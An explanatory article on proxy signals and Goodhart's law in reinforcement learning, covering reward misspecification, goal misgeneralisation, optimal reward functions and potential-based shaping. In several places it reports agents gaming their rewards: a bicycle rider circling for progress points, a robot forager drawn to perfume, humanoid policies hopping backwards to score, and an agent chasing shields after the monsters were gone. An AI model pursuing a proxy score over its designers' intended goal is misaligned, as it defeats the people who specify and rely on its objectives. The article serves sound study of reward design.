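# Proxy signals and Goodhart's law: how agents come to follow a cue instead of the goal it stands for

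## What a proxy signal is and how it can fail

A proxy signal, or proxy, is a measurable quantity used to train or guide an agent in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Engineers who train artificial agents also need proxies, because training procedures work on numbers and the engineers' goals are rarely numerical. A proxy fails when it diverges from the goal. Economists, biologists and machine-learning researchers have studied how this happens, often under the name of Goodhart's law, which is roughly the idea that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it as a target.

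A simple example is a foraging animal that cannot sense nutrition but can smell. Richer patches usually smell stronger, so its rule is to go to the strongest smell. The table below uses arbitrary units, and its last row is a later arrival.

| Patch | Smell | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Clover | 2 | 1 |
| Mushrooms | 3 | 4 |
| Berries | 5 | 5 |
| Plums | 8 | 9 |
| Figs | 9 | 8 |
| Spilled perfume (added later) | 12 | 0 |

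When only the first five patches are present, the forager walks to the figs and eats 8 units. The plums would have given it 9, so it gets only one unit less by following the rule. After somebody spills the perfume, the forager follows the same rule to the spill and eats nothing.

The *true objective* here is food eaten. More generally, it is what a designer wants or what natural selection favours. Smell is a *cue*, a feature of the environment that an agent can sense and that correlates with the true objective. A cue becomes a proxy signal once it trains or guides the agent in place of the objective. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth calls a proxy like smell a correlated proxy, because smell is not part of what the forager needs. A subset proxy covers only some parts of the goal, as a step counter does with health.

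A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state, such as "go to the strongest smell". If the forager learns, it also has a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action, and it learns by trying to maximise that number. One reward function might be based on the smell of the patch the forager reaches, and another on the food it eats there. In biology, *fitness* means expected reproductive success, which food helps but does not guarantee. In simulations, it means the score researchers use to select agents or reward functions.

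*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly search, training or natural selection favours a high proxy score. A forager that searches the whole valley for the strongest smell puts much more pressure on smell than one that settles for any patch with a smell of 5. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations that shaped an agent and those it later meets, and the perfume is a small example. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes distribution shift as a systematic difference between the training distribution and the test distribution.

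### The shaping process and the agent

Behaviour like the forager's comes from both the process that shapes the agent (evolution, or a designer with a training procedure) and the agent itself, which learns and acts. A proxy can fail at either level, and the two failures can look identical to an outside observer.

A designer might want a robot to bring in food but have only a smell sensor to score it with. She gives the robot one point per unit of smell, and it finds perfume and collects 12 points. The robot has learned successfully, but from the wrong signal. Researchers call the flaw in the signal *misspecification* and the resulting behaviour *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the proxy without achieving the true objective.

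Now suppose she weighs the food and rewards the robot only for that. She also gives the robot a camera, so it could in principle tell a fig from a puddle. During training it meets only the first five patches. Following smell earns 8 there, while the best policy earns 9, so training may well settle on following smell. When the perfume appears, the robot walks to it and earns no reward. The reward signal was right this time, but the robot had learned to follow something correlated with it. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues, in a new setting, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

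*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains how an agent can learn to follow a proxy even when its feedback is correct. Training selects one function from a large family of functions that map the agent's observations to actions, based on performance on the training data. Two functions can both perform well on that data but produce different actions elsewhere. Which one training selects depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of a network.

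One of their experiments resembles the forager example. An agent on a grid earned +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. They then ran it for 200 steps. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but this agent kept capably gathering shields and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had therefore seen a grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. More varied experience fixed the problem here without any change to the reward.

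*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a model trained on an objective may learn to pursue a proxy for it instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen together. For example, the designer might reward the robot for smell, and the robot might learn to head for the corner of the field where the figs happened to be.

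Shah and colleagues use the word "goal" for behaviour that looks like a competent solution to some task, and they do not require the system to represent a goal internally. A robot with a blocked nose that wanders in circles has also failed, but it has lost its competence and pursues nothing in particular. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* adds that researchers could not yet show conclusively that the known examples involved a learned goal of the kind the theory describes.

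Evolution has the same two levels, and a single case can involve both. *Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay that grew out of a workshop class on practical reasoning, gives the familiar example of sugar. Primates that liked sweet things ate more fruit, got more nutrients and left more descendants. Natural selection acted on survival and reproduction, so in that sense the signal was right, but it produced an animal with a taste for something that was only correlated with them. That taste then serves as the reward for what the animal learns during its life, and at that level the signal can be wrong.

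### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries, including the United Kingdom, began using monetary targets. They wanted to control inflation but needed something more manageable to aim for, so they tended to pick whichever measure of the money supply had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In his short account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen.

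At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He writes that he meant it as a joke and based it on only limited observation. The wording most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's, from 1997. Goodhart attributes the collapse to incentives. People change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities that set it have their own reasons for wanting to report success.

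Later writers applied the law far beyond central banking, and it came to cover several different things. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants, which Garrabrant first set out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

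*Regressional* Goodhart happens under ordinary conditions. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. A patch with a very strong smell probably holds a lot of food, but it probably also smells stronger than its food warrants. A forager that picks by smell selects for both, which is how the figs beat the plums. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this problem. It is also the most benign variant, because a forager with only this problem should still go to the strongest smell and expect a little less food than the smell suggests.

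*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for high values of the proxy leads into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose that between a smell of 2 and a smell of 9, stronger means riper, but at 11 the fruit is rotting. A forager that learned on ordinary patches and then seeks out the most pungent heap will go hungry or fall ill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolating beyond the data and interpolating within them. The relationship changes sharply in the extremal case, which makes the failure harder to foresee.

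In *causal* Goodhart, the agent fails because it changes the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the goal. Ripeness causes both a berry's smell and its food value, so a forager that tramples berries to make them smell stronger gets no more food. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for this kind of failure, which is whether the problem goes away when the agent only chooses among patches as it finds them. Garrabrant wrote there that he could not think of a good example from AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies optimisation against a learned stand-in for a better measure of quality, offers a hypothetical one. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the learned scorer may come to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

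*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent, such as a rival that wants the figs for itself. The rival watches where the forager goes and rubs fig skins on an empty log at the far end of the field. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies adversarial Goodhart as the main mechanism behind the original law. Goodhart himself has since applied the idea to machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who are subject to a prediction model and manipulate its inputs at some cost to themselves.

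The variants often occur together. The perfume in the table is an extremal failure if it spilled by accident, and an adversarial one if a trapper poured it out. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The first objection has some merit, because an error of one unit is hardly the same phenomenon as a total loss of food.

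### A small cost and a collapse

Garrabrant partly agreed with that objection. In a comment under *Goodhart's Imperius*, he imagined fruits whose sugar and nutrient contents are closely correlated. Anyone who picks the sweetest fruit reliably gets fewer nutrients than someone who picks the most nutritious one. He was reluctant to call this Goodhart's law, since it is just the loss that comes with using a proxy. Then he added a rare fruit that is pure sugar. Because it is rare, it barely changes the correlation, but someone who searches hard enough for sugar will end up choosing it and get no nutrients. Someone who searched less thoroughly would have picked an ordinary sweet fruit and gotten nutrients too.

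The same thing happens in the forager's field when it is large. If the field has 200 patches of each of the five ordinary kinds and one perfume spill, the spill lowers the correlation between smell and food only from 0.95 to 0.94. A forager that picks at random among all the patches with a smell of 8 or more averages about 8.5 units of food, but one that goes to the strongest smell gets none. A high correlation across ordinary patches is therefore weak evidence of how much food there is where the smell is strongest.

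Garrabrant also argued that pure sugar, which was missing from the ancestral diet, is common now because people went looking for sugar, so optimisation itself created the conditions in which the proxy fails. An accidental perfume spill is different, because the forager's liking for smell did not cause it.

Neth defines two measures that distinguish falling short of the best outcome from ending up worse off than before. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best true value available minus the true value the agent gets by maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the status quo minus that same quantity. Suppose the forager now lives on berries, worth 5, and the best food available is worth 9. If it follows smell to the figs, worth 8, its ideal loss is 9 − 8 = 1 and its actual loss is 5 − 8 = −3, which is a gain. If it follows smell to the perfume, worth 0, the two losses are 9 and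 5, and it would have done better to stay with the berries.

Which of these outcomes an agent should expect depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. It also finds that when very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which compares neuroscience, economics and ecology, notes that the proxy and the goal often diverge only partially.

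### Why anyone uses a proxy

The forager has little choice but to follow a cue, because it cannot sense the nutrients in a distant plum. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the decision-maker likewise cannot act on the goal itself because its knowledge is incomplete. When an agent can measure the goal, but only by giving up resources, Neth's ideal loss is the most it should give up. Among the five ordinary patches, a forager should give up at most one unit of food to test for nutrition. When perfume is present, that limit rises to nine.

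Other objectives can be measured, but the results come too rarely for an agent to learn from them. An animal reproduces only a few times in its life, if at all, so it cannot use its reproductive success to learn which feeding patch to visit on a given day.

Rewards can also be delayed. Food benefits a forager long after it chose a direction, and a learner has to connect the two. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for learning from reward by trial and error, does this by keeping a running estimate of the reward still to come and correcting it whenever events differ from the estimate. On the forager's first trip, the food is unexpected, so the method raises the estimate for the moment just before the food. On later trips it raises the estimate for earlier moments, until the smell alone predicts a meal. From then on, the estimate rises when the forager notices the smell, and the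 food, now fully expected, causes no further correction. A learner whose only reward is food thus comes to value the cue, which helps it because the cue arrives while there is still a decision to make.

*Goodhart's Imperius* describes experiments in which monkeys that behaved correctly saw a "victory" screen and, shortly afterwards, received juice. Their dopamine rose at first in response to the juice, but later in response to the screen. The essay interprets this as the brain rewarding the monkey for a proxy. A commenter replied that dopamine signals an error in the prediction of reward, not pleasure, and that temporal-difference learning explains the shift.

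Another reader thought the essay too gloomy. He argued that people function pretty well, so most of the brain's proxies must be fine, and he wondered what the ratio of useful to useless ones was. Neither he nor the person who replied estimated it. The person who replied said that evolution rarely builds in much of a buffer, and that because brains were just about adequate to ancestral conditions, a proxy need not get much worse in new ones before the harm shows.

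## Deciding whether to reward a cue, and how strongly

A temporal-difference learner rewarded only for food comes to value smell anyway, so rewarding smell as well may seem pointless, and the usual advice is not to do it. In their textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), Sutton and Barto recommend using reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how. Few designers follow this advice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that even Sutton and Barto depart from it in one example, where they add a bonus to an agent's reward to make it explore.

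Designers who reward a cue as well as the true objective usually do so to save time, because an agent rewarded only for success may rarely earn any reward. An agent with unlimited time and a learning method well suited to its environment would eventually learn to succeed without the cue. Real agents have neither, so they can achieve less of the true objective when it is the only thing rewarded.

### The optimal reward function

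Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a precise form. To test a reward function *r* on a learning agent *A*, they draw an environment at random from those the agent might face, let the agent spend its lifetime there learning from *r*, and record everything that happens as a history *h*. A fitness function *F* turns the history into a number. The optimal reward function for *A* is the one with the highest average fitness over many such lifetimes:

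r*(A) = argmax over r in R(A) of E[F(h)]

R(A) is the set of reward functions the agent can use, and E is the average over both the choice of environment and the chance events in each lifetime.

For the robot forager, *F* would be the amount of food it eats in its lifetime. R(A) might contain every function of the form "food plus *w* times smell". To find the best one, the designer would try different values of *w* and measure how much food the robot ate each time, ignoring how much reward it collected.

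If the set of reward functions R(A) includes one that rewards only fitness, the optimal function can never do worse than that one, because the search could have picked it. This is true by definition, and only experiments can show how much better the optimal function does. By the same definition, which function is optimal depends on the agent, so a slow learner and a fast one may need different rewards in the same environment.

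### A reward for water

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation called Hungry-Thirsty. The world is a 6 × 6 grid, which walls divide into four connected rooms. Each lifetime lasts 75,000 steps, with food fixed in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating makes it not hungry for one step, which adds one to its fitness. Drinking makes it not thirsty, and on each later step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Water adds nothing to fitness, but eating fails when the agent is thirsty. Not being thirsty is therefore a cue, because the agent can sense it and can eat only in that state.

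The agents used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a separate estimate, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each state *s*. After each step it corrects the estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here *r* is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99, makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward.

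The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers tried 3,240 combinations. They scored each one with whichever learning rate and amount of random exploration suited it best. The best function was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

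The lower row looks odd, because a meal earns more if the agent ends up thirsty. Singh and colleagues ignored that row when they measured how much a reward function penalised thirst, because agents were so rarely in either of its states. They defined the thirst penalty as the difference between the two values in the upper row, here −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04.

Many reward functions in the search did better than any that rewarded only fitness, and every one of them penalized thirst. This may be because the update rule carries the value of a meal back by only one step per visit, so if food is several steps away, the agent needs several trips before it learns that drinking has value. With a thirst penalty, the agent learns something from its first drink, because its loss per step immediately falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

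Negative rewards also help the agent explore. Its estimates for all actions start close to zero. If every hungry step gives a negative reward, the estimate for an action falls once the agent has tried it, so the agent moves on to untried actions. A function that rewards eating and gives zero for everything else has no such effect, and the best function of that kind did very poorly.

Average fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value did better than reward functions that ignored thirst. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for far longer than the best one did, but they made this state so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough.

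A rough calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a drink always lasts ten steps, the average in the experiment, and the food is six steps from the water. An agent that goes back and forth spends six steps walking to the food, four eating, six walking back and one drinking. In those 17 steps it eats four times and is free of thirst for ten. If a meal earns 1 and each step without thirst earns *w*, the agent averages (4 + 10*w*)/17 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages *w*. Staying earns more once *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and an agent that maximises such a reward perfectly will stop eating. In the experiment, fitness peaked at a penalty far below that. One likely reason is that a learner finds the reward at the water sooner than the reward at the food, and can settle there even when travelling would earn more in the long run.

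The best function rewarded relief from thirst but contained nothing about where the water was, because the location changed from one lifetime to the next. Each agent learned the location for itself and ended up walking back and forth between the two corners. Singh and colleagues see a general division in which the reward function captures what is true in all the environments and learning captures what is true in only one. When deciding whether to reward a cue, a designer can first ask whether it helps in every environment the agent may meet. If it does, it is a candidate for direct reward, and if it helps in only some of them, the agent can learn it there.

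The four numbers in the table are the best of 3,240 candidates, not an exact optimum. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) searched the same domain with genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs. He found a better reward function that used the same two inputs, and a slightly better one still when the program could also use the agent's position. Adding irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

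### Rewards for exploring

The agents in Hungry-Thirsty were short of time. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, added an experiment in which the agent could not have solved the problem in any amount of time. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square.

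This bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model assumes that what the bird senses now is all there is to know. It keeps no record of which corridors the bird has just checked, and it predicts food wherever the bird has found food before. The researchers gave the bird a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for doing something it had not done recently:

reward = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

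where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state.

Birds rewarded only for eating, the true objective, got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in a lifetime, while birds that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function had β₁ = 0.147 and β₂ = 0.989, and birds given it ate 408.7. The eating-only birds got stuck because their model was faulty, and the reward for novelty worked because it kept birds moving despite the model's predictions. Extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best would not have helped, because the best plan a bird could make for the eating-only reward was the one that got it stuck.

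The best weight on the cue differed greatly between the two experiments. An action the bird last took ten steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, which is six times the reward for eating a worm. In Hungry-Thirsty, the thirst penalty was less than a tenth of the reward for a meal. The best weight probably depends on whether the agent can collect the cue without getting the food. A bird that keeps visiting neglected squares will pass the ends of the corridors, where eating a worm takes only one step. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent that stays at the water never comes near the food.

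Both papers describe a box experiment that falls between these two. Food sits in closed boxes and escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version, there is no food during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized a hungry step by 0.01 instead of 0.05 when a box was half open, so agents learned to find and open boxes while they were still empty, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Other functions led agents to keep the boxes open for even longer, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

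The 2010 paper concludes that a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. It quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who make a similar argument about people. They argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by simply maximising its number of descendants, but that without that understanding, also wanting food and sex has evolutionary value.

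### Signals that evolved with the learner

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by trying thousands of them and counting the food. Natural selection has to produce an animal's reward system by mutation, along with the behaviour it guides. Batali and Grundy simulated this in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), starting from an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved agents with two neural networks, one to choose actions and the other to evaluate the results and train the first. According to Batali and Grundy, the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, which also determined which agents reproduced and which died, so the evaluation was fairly simple. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether an evaluator could evolve when its inputs were much harder to interpret.

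They built three small worlds, each with 16 numbered states and four actions. Every state has a fitness of −1, 0 or +1. In *count-flip*, an action flips one binary digit of the state's number, and fitness depends on how many of the digits are ones. In *mod-inc*, an action adds between 0 and 3 to the number, and fitness depends on the remainder after dividing by three. In *small-world*, the rules for movement and fitness are simpler, but their cycles are out of step, so the best action is still fairly hard to work out.

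The agents saw only the four binary digits and never received any information about fitness. In the simplest design with learning, the evaluation network scored each new state between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 made the agent more likely to repeat its last action in the same situation, and a lower score made it less likely. The evaluation network stayed fixed during an agent's life and changed only by mutation between generations. The table gives average fitness after 200 generations, for agents with and without learning, and the correlation between the evolved scores and true fitness. A pass is one visit to each of the 16 states.

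| World | No learning | 100 passes | 500 passes | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 | about 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | about 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 | just over 0.7 |

Learning reliably helped only in small-world, partly because fitness also counted the mistakes agents made while learning. The evolved evaluator was also most accurate there, so a signal has to track the objective reasonably well before learning from it is worthwhile.

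Even there, the evaluators made systematic errors, some of them useful. One small-world agent's evaluator gave high scores to states 2, 10 and 14, although their fitness is 0. From state 12, the agent can reach only states 13, 14 and 15, with fitness −1, 0 and 0. An evaluator that gave high scores only to states with a fitness of +1 would have given all three low scores and the agent little guidance. This one gave 14 a high score, so the agent learned to go there and avoided the harmful state 13.

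Batali and Grundy also evolved agents that learned from the exact score, and one of these overvalued the same three states, so the error doesn't seem to be just a side effect of a signal that amounts to yes or no. Batali and Grundy suggest that such errors also make learning easier, because the agent keeps returning to a few acceptable states and has less of the world to learn about.

In a third design, the agent learned a model to predict the results of its actions and used the evaluator to choose among the predictions. One such agent's model merged the 16 states into eight, which did no harm because the states it merged had the same fitness.

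Batali and Grundy call any generalisation from three such simple worlds provisional. They also infer the benefits from the networks of individual agents. A more direct test would be to give agents the exact fitness function and see whether they did worse. Still, their results agree with the bird case. A designer has to judge a reward function by what an agent does after learning from it, not by how closely it resembles the true objective.

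### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward function that makes up for one agent's limitations may be wrong for an agent with different ones. Booth and colleagues studied this in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. They use the term *learning context* for the combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average score, on the true objective, of agents that learn from *r* in the contexts D. A reward function r₁ is *overfit* to a few contexts D₁ if there is another function r₂ such that

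M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of contexts. In other words, r₁ wins where the designer tested it and loses in general.

Researchers scored 5,196 reward functions under different Q-learning settings and different algorithms. Some functions that trained good agents in one context trained poor ones in another, and the functions' rankings by score were largely uncorrelated between contexts.

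The discount factor, which Booth and colleagues set to 0.99, 0.8 or 0.5, shows how this can happen. At 0.99, a meal worth 1 that is six steps away has a present value of 0.94. At 0.5 it is worth only 0.016, which is less than the thirst penalty of 0.04 for a single step. The agent then faces a very different problem, even though the four rewards are the same. A discount factor of 0.5 is a strange choice for a task with long walks, but they also found overfitting when they changed only the learning rate or the algorithm.

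They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for this task, choosing the algorithm, settings and reward themselves. 68% of the experts overfit their reward functions to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted, even though the task was simple and the grid small. The experts tended to judge how good each state and action was by itself, whereas the learning algorithm adds up reward over time. For example, a designer might give 1 for a meal and 0.6 for each step without thirst. This ranks the two correctly, but if the food is six steps from the water, the agent may stay at the water permanently because the smaller rewards add up.

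Under Singh and colleagues' definition, a reward function isn't necessarily bad if the policy that maximises it is not the one the designer wants, because a limited learner may never find that policy. But such a reward is fragile, because if the designer later switches to a stronger learner, it may find the policy and behave worse than the weaker one did.

Even so, most designers work by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports similar results from correspondence with researchers about their published work on self-driving. In all eight cases where they described how they had designed the reward, they had adjusted it until the agent behaved satisfactorily.

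More recently, researchers have used language models to do this work. The model writes several reward functions as computer code, an agent is trained on each, and the model revises the best function after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods under matched conditions. In one example from the paper, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. All eight passed a preliminary check, but the best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

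The study also tested 30 design choices, taken from existing methods or proposed by the researchers, across several tasks and methods. Only four clearly helped, all simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the feedback. Most had small or inconclusive effects when the researchers moved them to new tasks and methods. Booth and colleagues found much the same for the reward functions themselves. Extra rounds of revision also brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

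### Finding the weight

The experiments of Singh and colleagues suggest a procedure for a designer who is considering rewarding a cue. For the robot forager, she would write the reward as food plus *w* times smell and train robots at a wide range of weights, including zero, because the best weight may be a small fraction of the reward for the objective or several times larger. She should also try closely spaced weights near the best result so far, since the peak can be narrow. At each weight she should readjust the learning rate and the amount of exploration, or she may reject a good weight because the settings did not suit it. A robot that moves at random is also a useful baseline, and the same kind of baseline would have shown at once that something was wrong with the bird.

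She then weighs the food and ignores the reward totals, which mean little when compared across functions with different scales. Recording how often each robot obtains the cue also helps. If smell goes up while food goes down, the cue's weight in the reward is too high. The best of many noisy results was probably also lucky, an effect called regressional Goodhart, so she should test the winner again in newly drawn fields before trusting its score.

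The score used to judge a reward function needs as much care as the reward function itself. In the comparison of language-model methods, the researchers scored agents with the benchmarks' own measures, and two of them then rated videos of the results. For the simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 policies scored above 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well on tasks that were supposed to involve walking or crawling. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, but hopping backwards is clearly not walking. In these cases the score was itself a proxy, and the search for the best reward function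 had optimised it.

When no measurement of the true objective exists, the designer can compare the reward with a person's judgement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's preferences. The paper acknowledges that this measure may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person wants.

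Next she repeats the test with other learners. If she will use only one algorithm with fixed settings, a reward that suits only that algorithm is acceptable. If the algorithm may change, she should prefer a weight that works reasonably well with all the likely algorithms over one that works best with one and fails with another. Booth and colleagues suggest choosing the reward and the other settings together, because fixing the reward first may rule out better combinations.

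The test environments should vary as well, and the hardest ones are not always the most informative. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a flawed reward that led a self-driving car to crash on a road with only two other vehicles. A method that picked test environments by difficulty would have missed this one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat a reward function only as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind, and act cautiously in others.

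Tuning can only find the best of the reward functions that the designer includes. *reward function design a starter pack*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects for this reason to relying on tuning for very capable AI. It accepts that the ideal reward function may have settings that nobody can predict without trial and error, but argues that adjusting them is useless if every function in the range leads to a bad outcome. On a smaller scale, if the robot does badly at every weight on smell, the designer needs a different cue.

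## Rewarding a cue without making it the goal

The robot can still score without eating, whatever weight the designer gives to smell. She can also change the form of the bonus so that the robot gains nothing by collecting the cue for its own sake.

The problem became well known through a simulated bicycle rider. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa(λ), a temporal-difference method, to train the rider to keep its balance while steering to a target 1,000 metres away. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never get that far, so they also rewarded it for progress towards the target. The rider learned to go round in circles, repeatedly earning the progress reward without reaching the target.

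On every lap, the rider earned points for getting closer to the target and lost none for getting further away, so each lap raised its total. The same thing can happen in the forager's field. Suppose the robot earns one point for each unit by which the smell rises and loses none when it falls. It walks from the clover (smell 2) to the mushrooms (3), on to the berries (5) and back to the clover, earning 1 + 2 = 3 points per lap. After four laps it has 12 points, while the best meal in the field is worth 9.

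An agent rewarded only when the smell gets stronger can collect reward by going round any loop where the smell varies. The rises around a loop must equal the falls, so the bonus always adds up to half the total size of all the changes, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) prove in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They also tested such a bonus on agents that had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a wall or a line of lava with one opening. Each agent could see only a small area around itself. It earned a task reward of just under 1 for reaching the goal, and a small bonus whenever it got closer. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever was worth up to about 2.0 after discounting. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task, and nearly all of their test episodes contained loops.

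### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem in every environment. The designer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is smell, the robot gains when the smell rises and pays when it falls.

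The proof consists of adding up the bonus over a whole trip. For three steps, through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The designer sets Φ to zero in any state that ends the trip, which removes the γⁿΦ(sₙ) term. If the trip never ends, the term shrinks towards zero because γⁿ does, as long as Φ stays within some limit. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀).

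The robot doesn't control where it starts, so the bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. Chance events don't change this, because the bonus adds up to the same amount on every path.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form will make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Designers can't rule this out in their own environment unless they know more about it. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of other forms. But such a bonus won't necessarily mislead the agent in the designer's environment, and the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty helped even though it had a different form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

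### Paying for a rise in smell and charging for a fall

If smell is the potential, γ = 0.99, and each leg of the robot's walk round the clover, mushrooms and berries takes one step, the walk now goes as follows.

| Leg | Bonus for rises only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Clover to mushrooms | 1 | 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97 |
| Mushrooms to berries | 2 | 0.99 × 5 − 3 = 1.95 |
| Berries to clover | 0 | 0.99 × 2 − 5 = −3.02 |

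With the potential-based reward, a lap totals −0.06 after discounting, so the robot loses slightly by circling. It gains nothing by trampling berries to make them smell stronger, because it loses the extra points when it leaves.

A designer can easily forget to deduct the smell points at the end of the trip. Suppose the robot starts where there is no smell, and the trip ends when it eats. At the plums it has earned about 8 points for smell, loses them as it finishes, and keeps 9 for the food. Without this deduction, the plums are worth 8 for smell plus 9 for food, and the figs 9 for smell plus 8 for food. Both total 17, so the robot has no reason to prefer the plums. If smell had a higher weight, it would prefer the figs.

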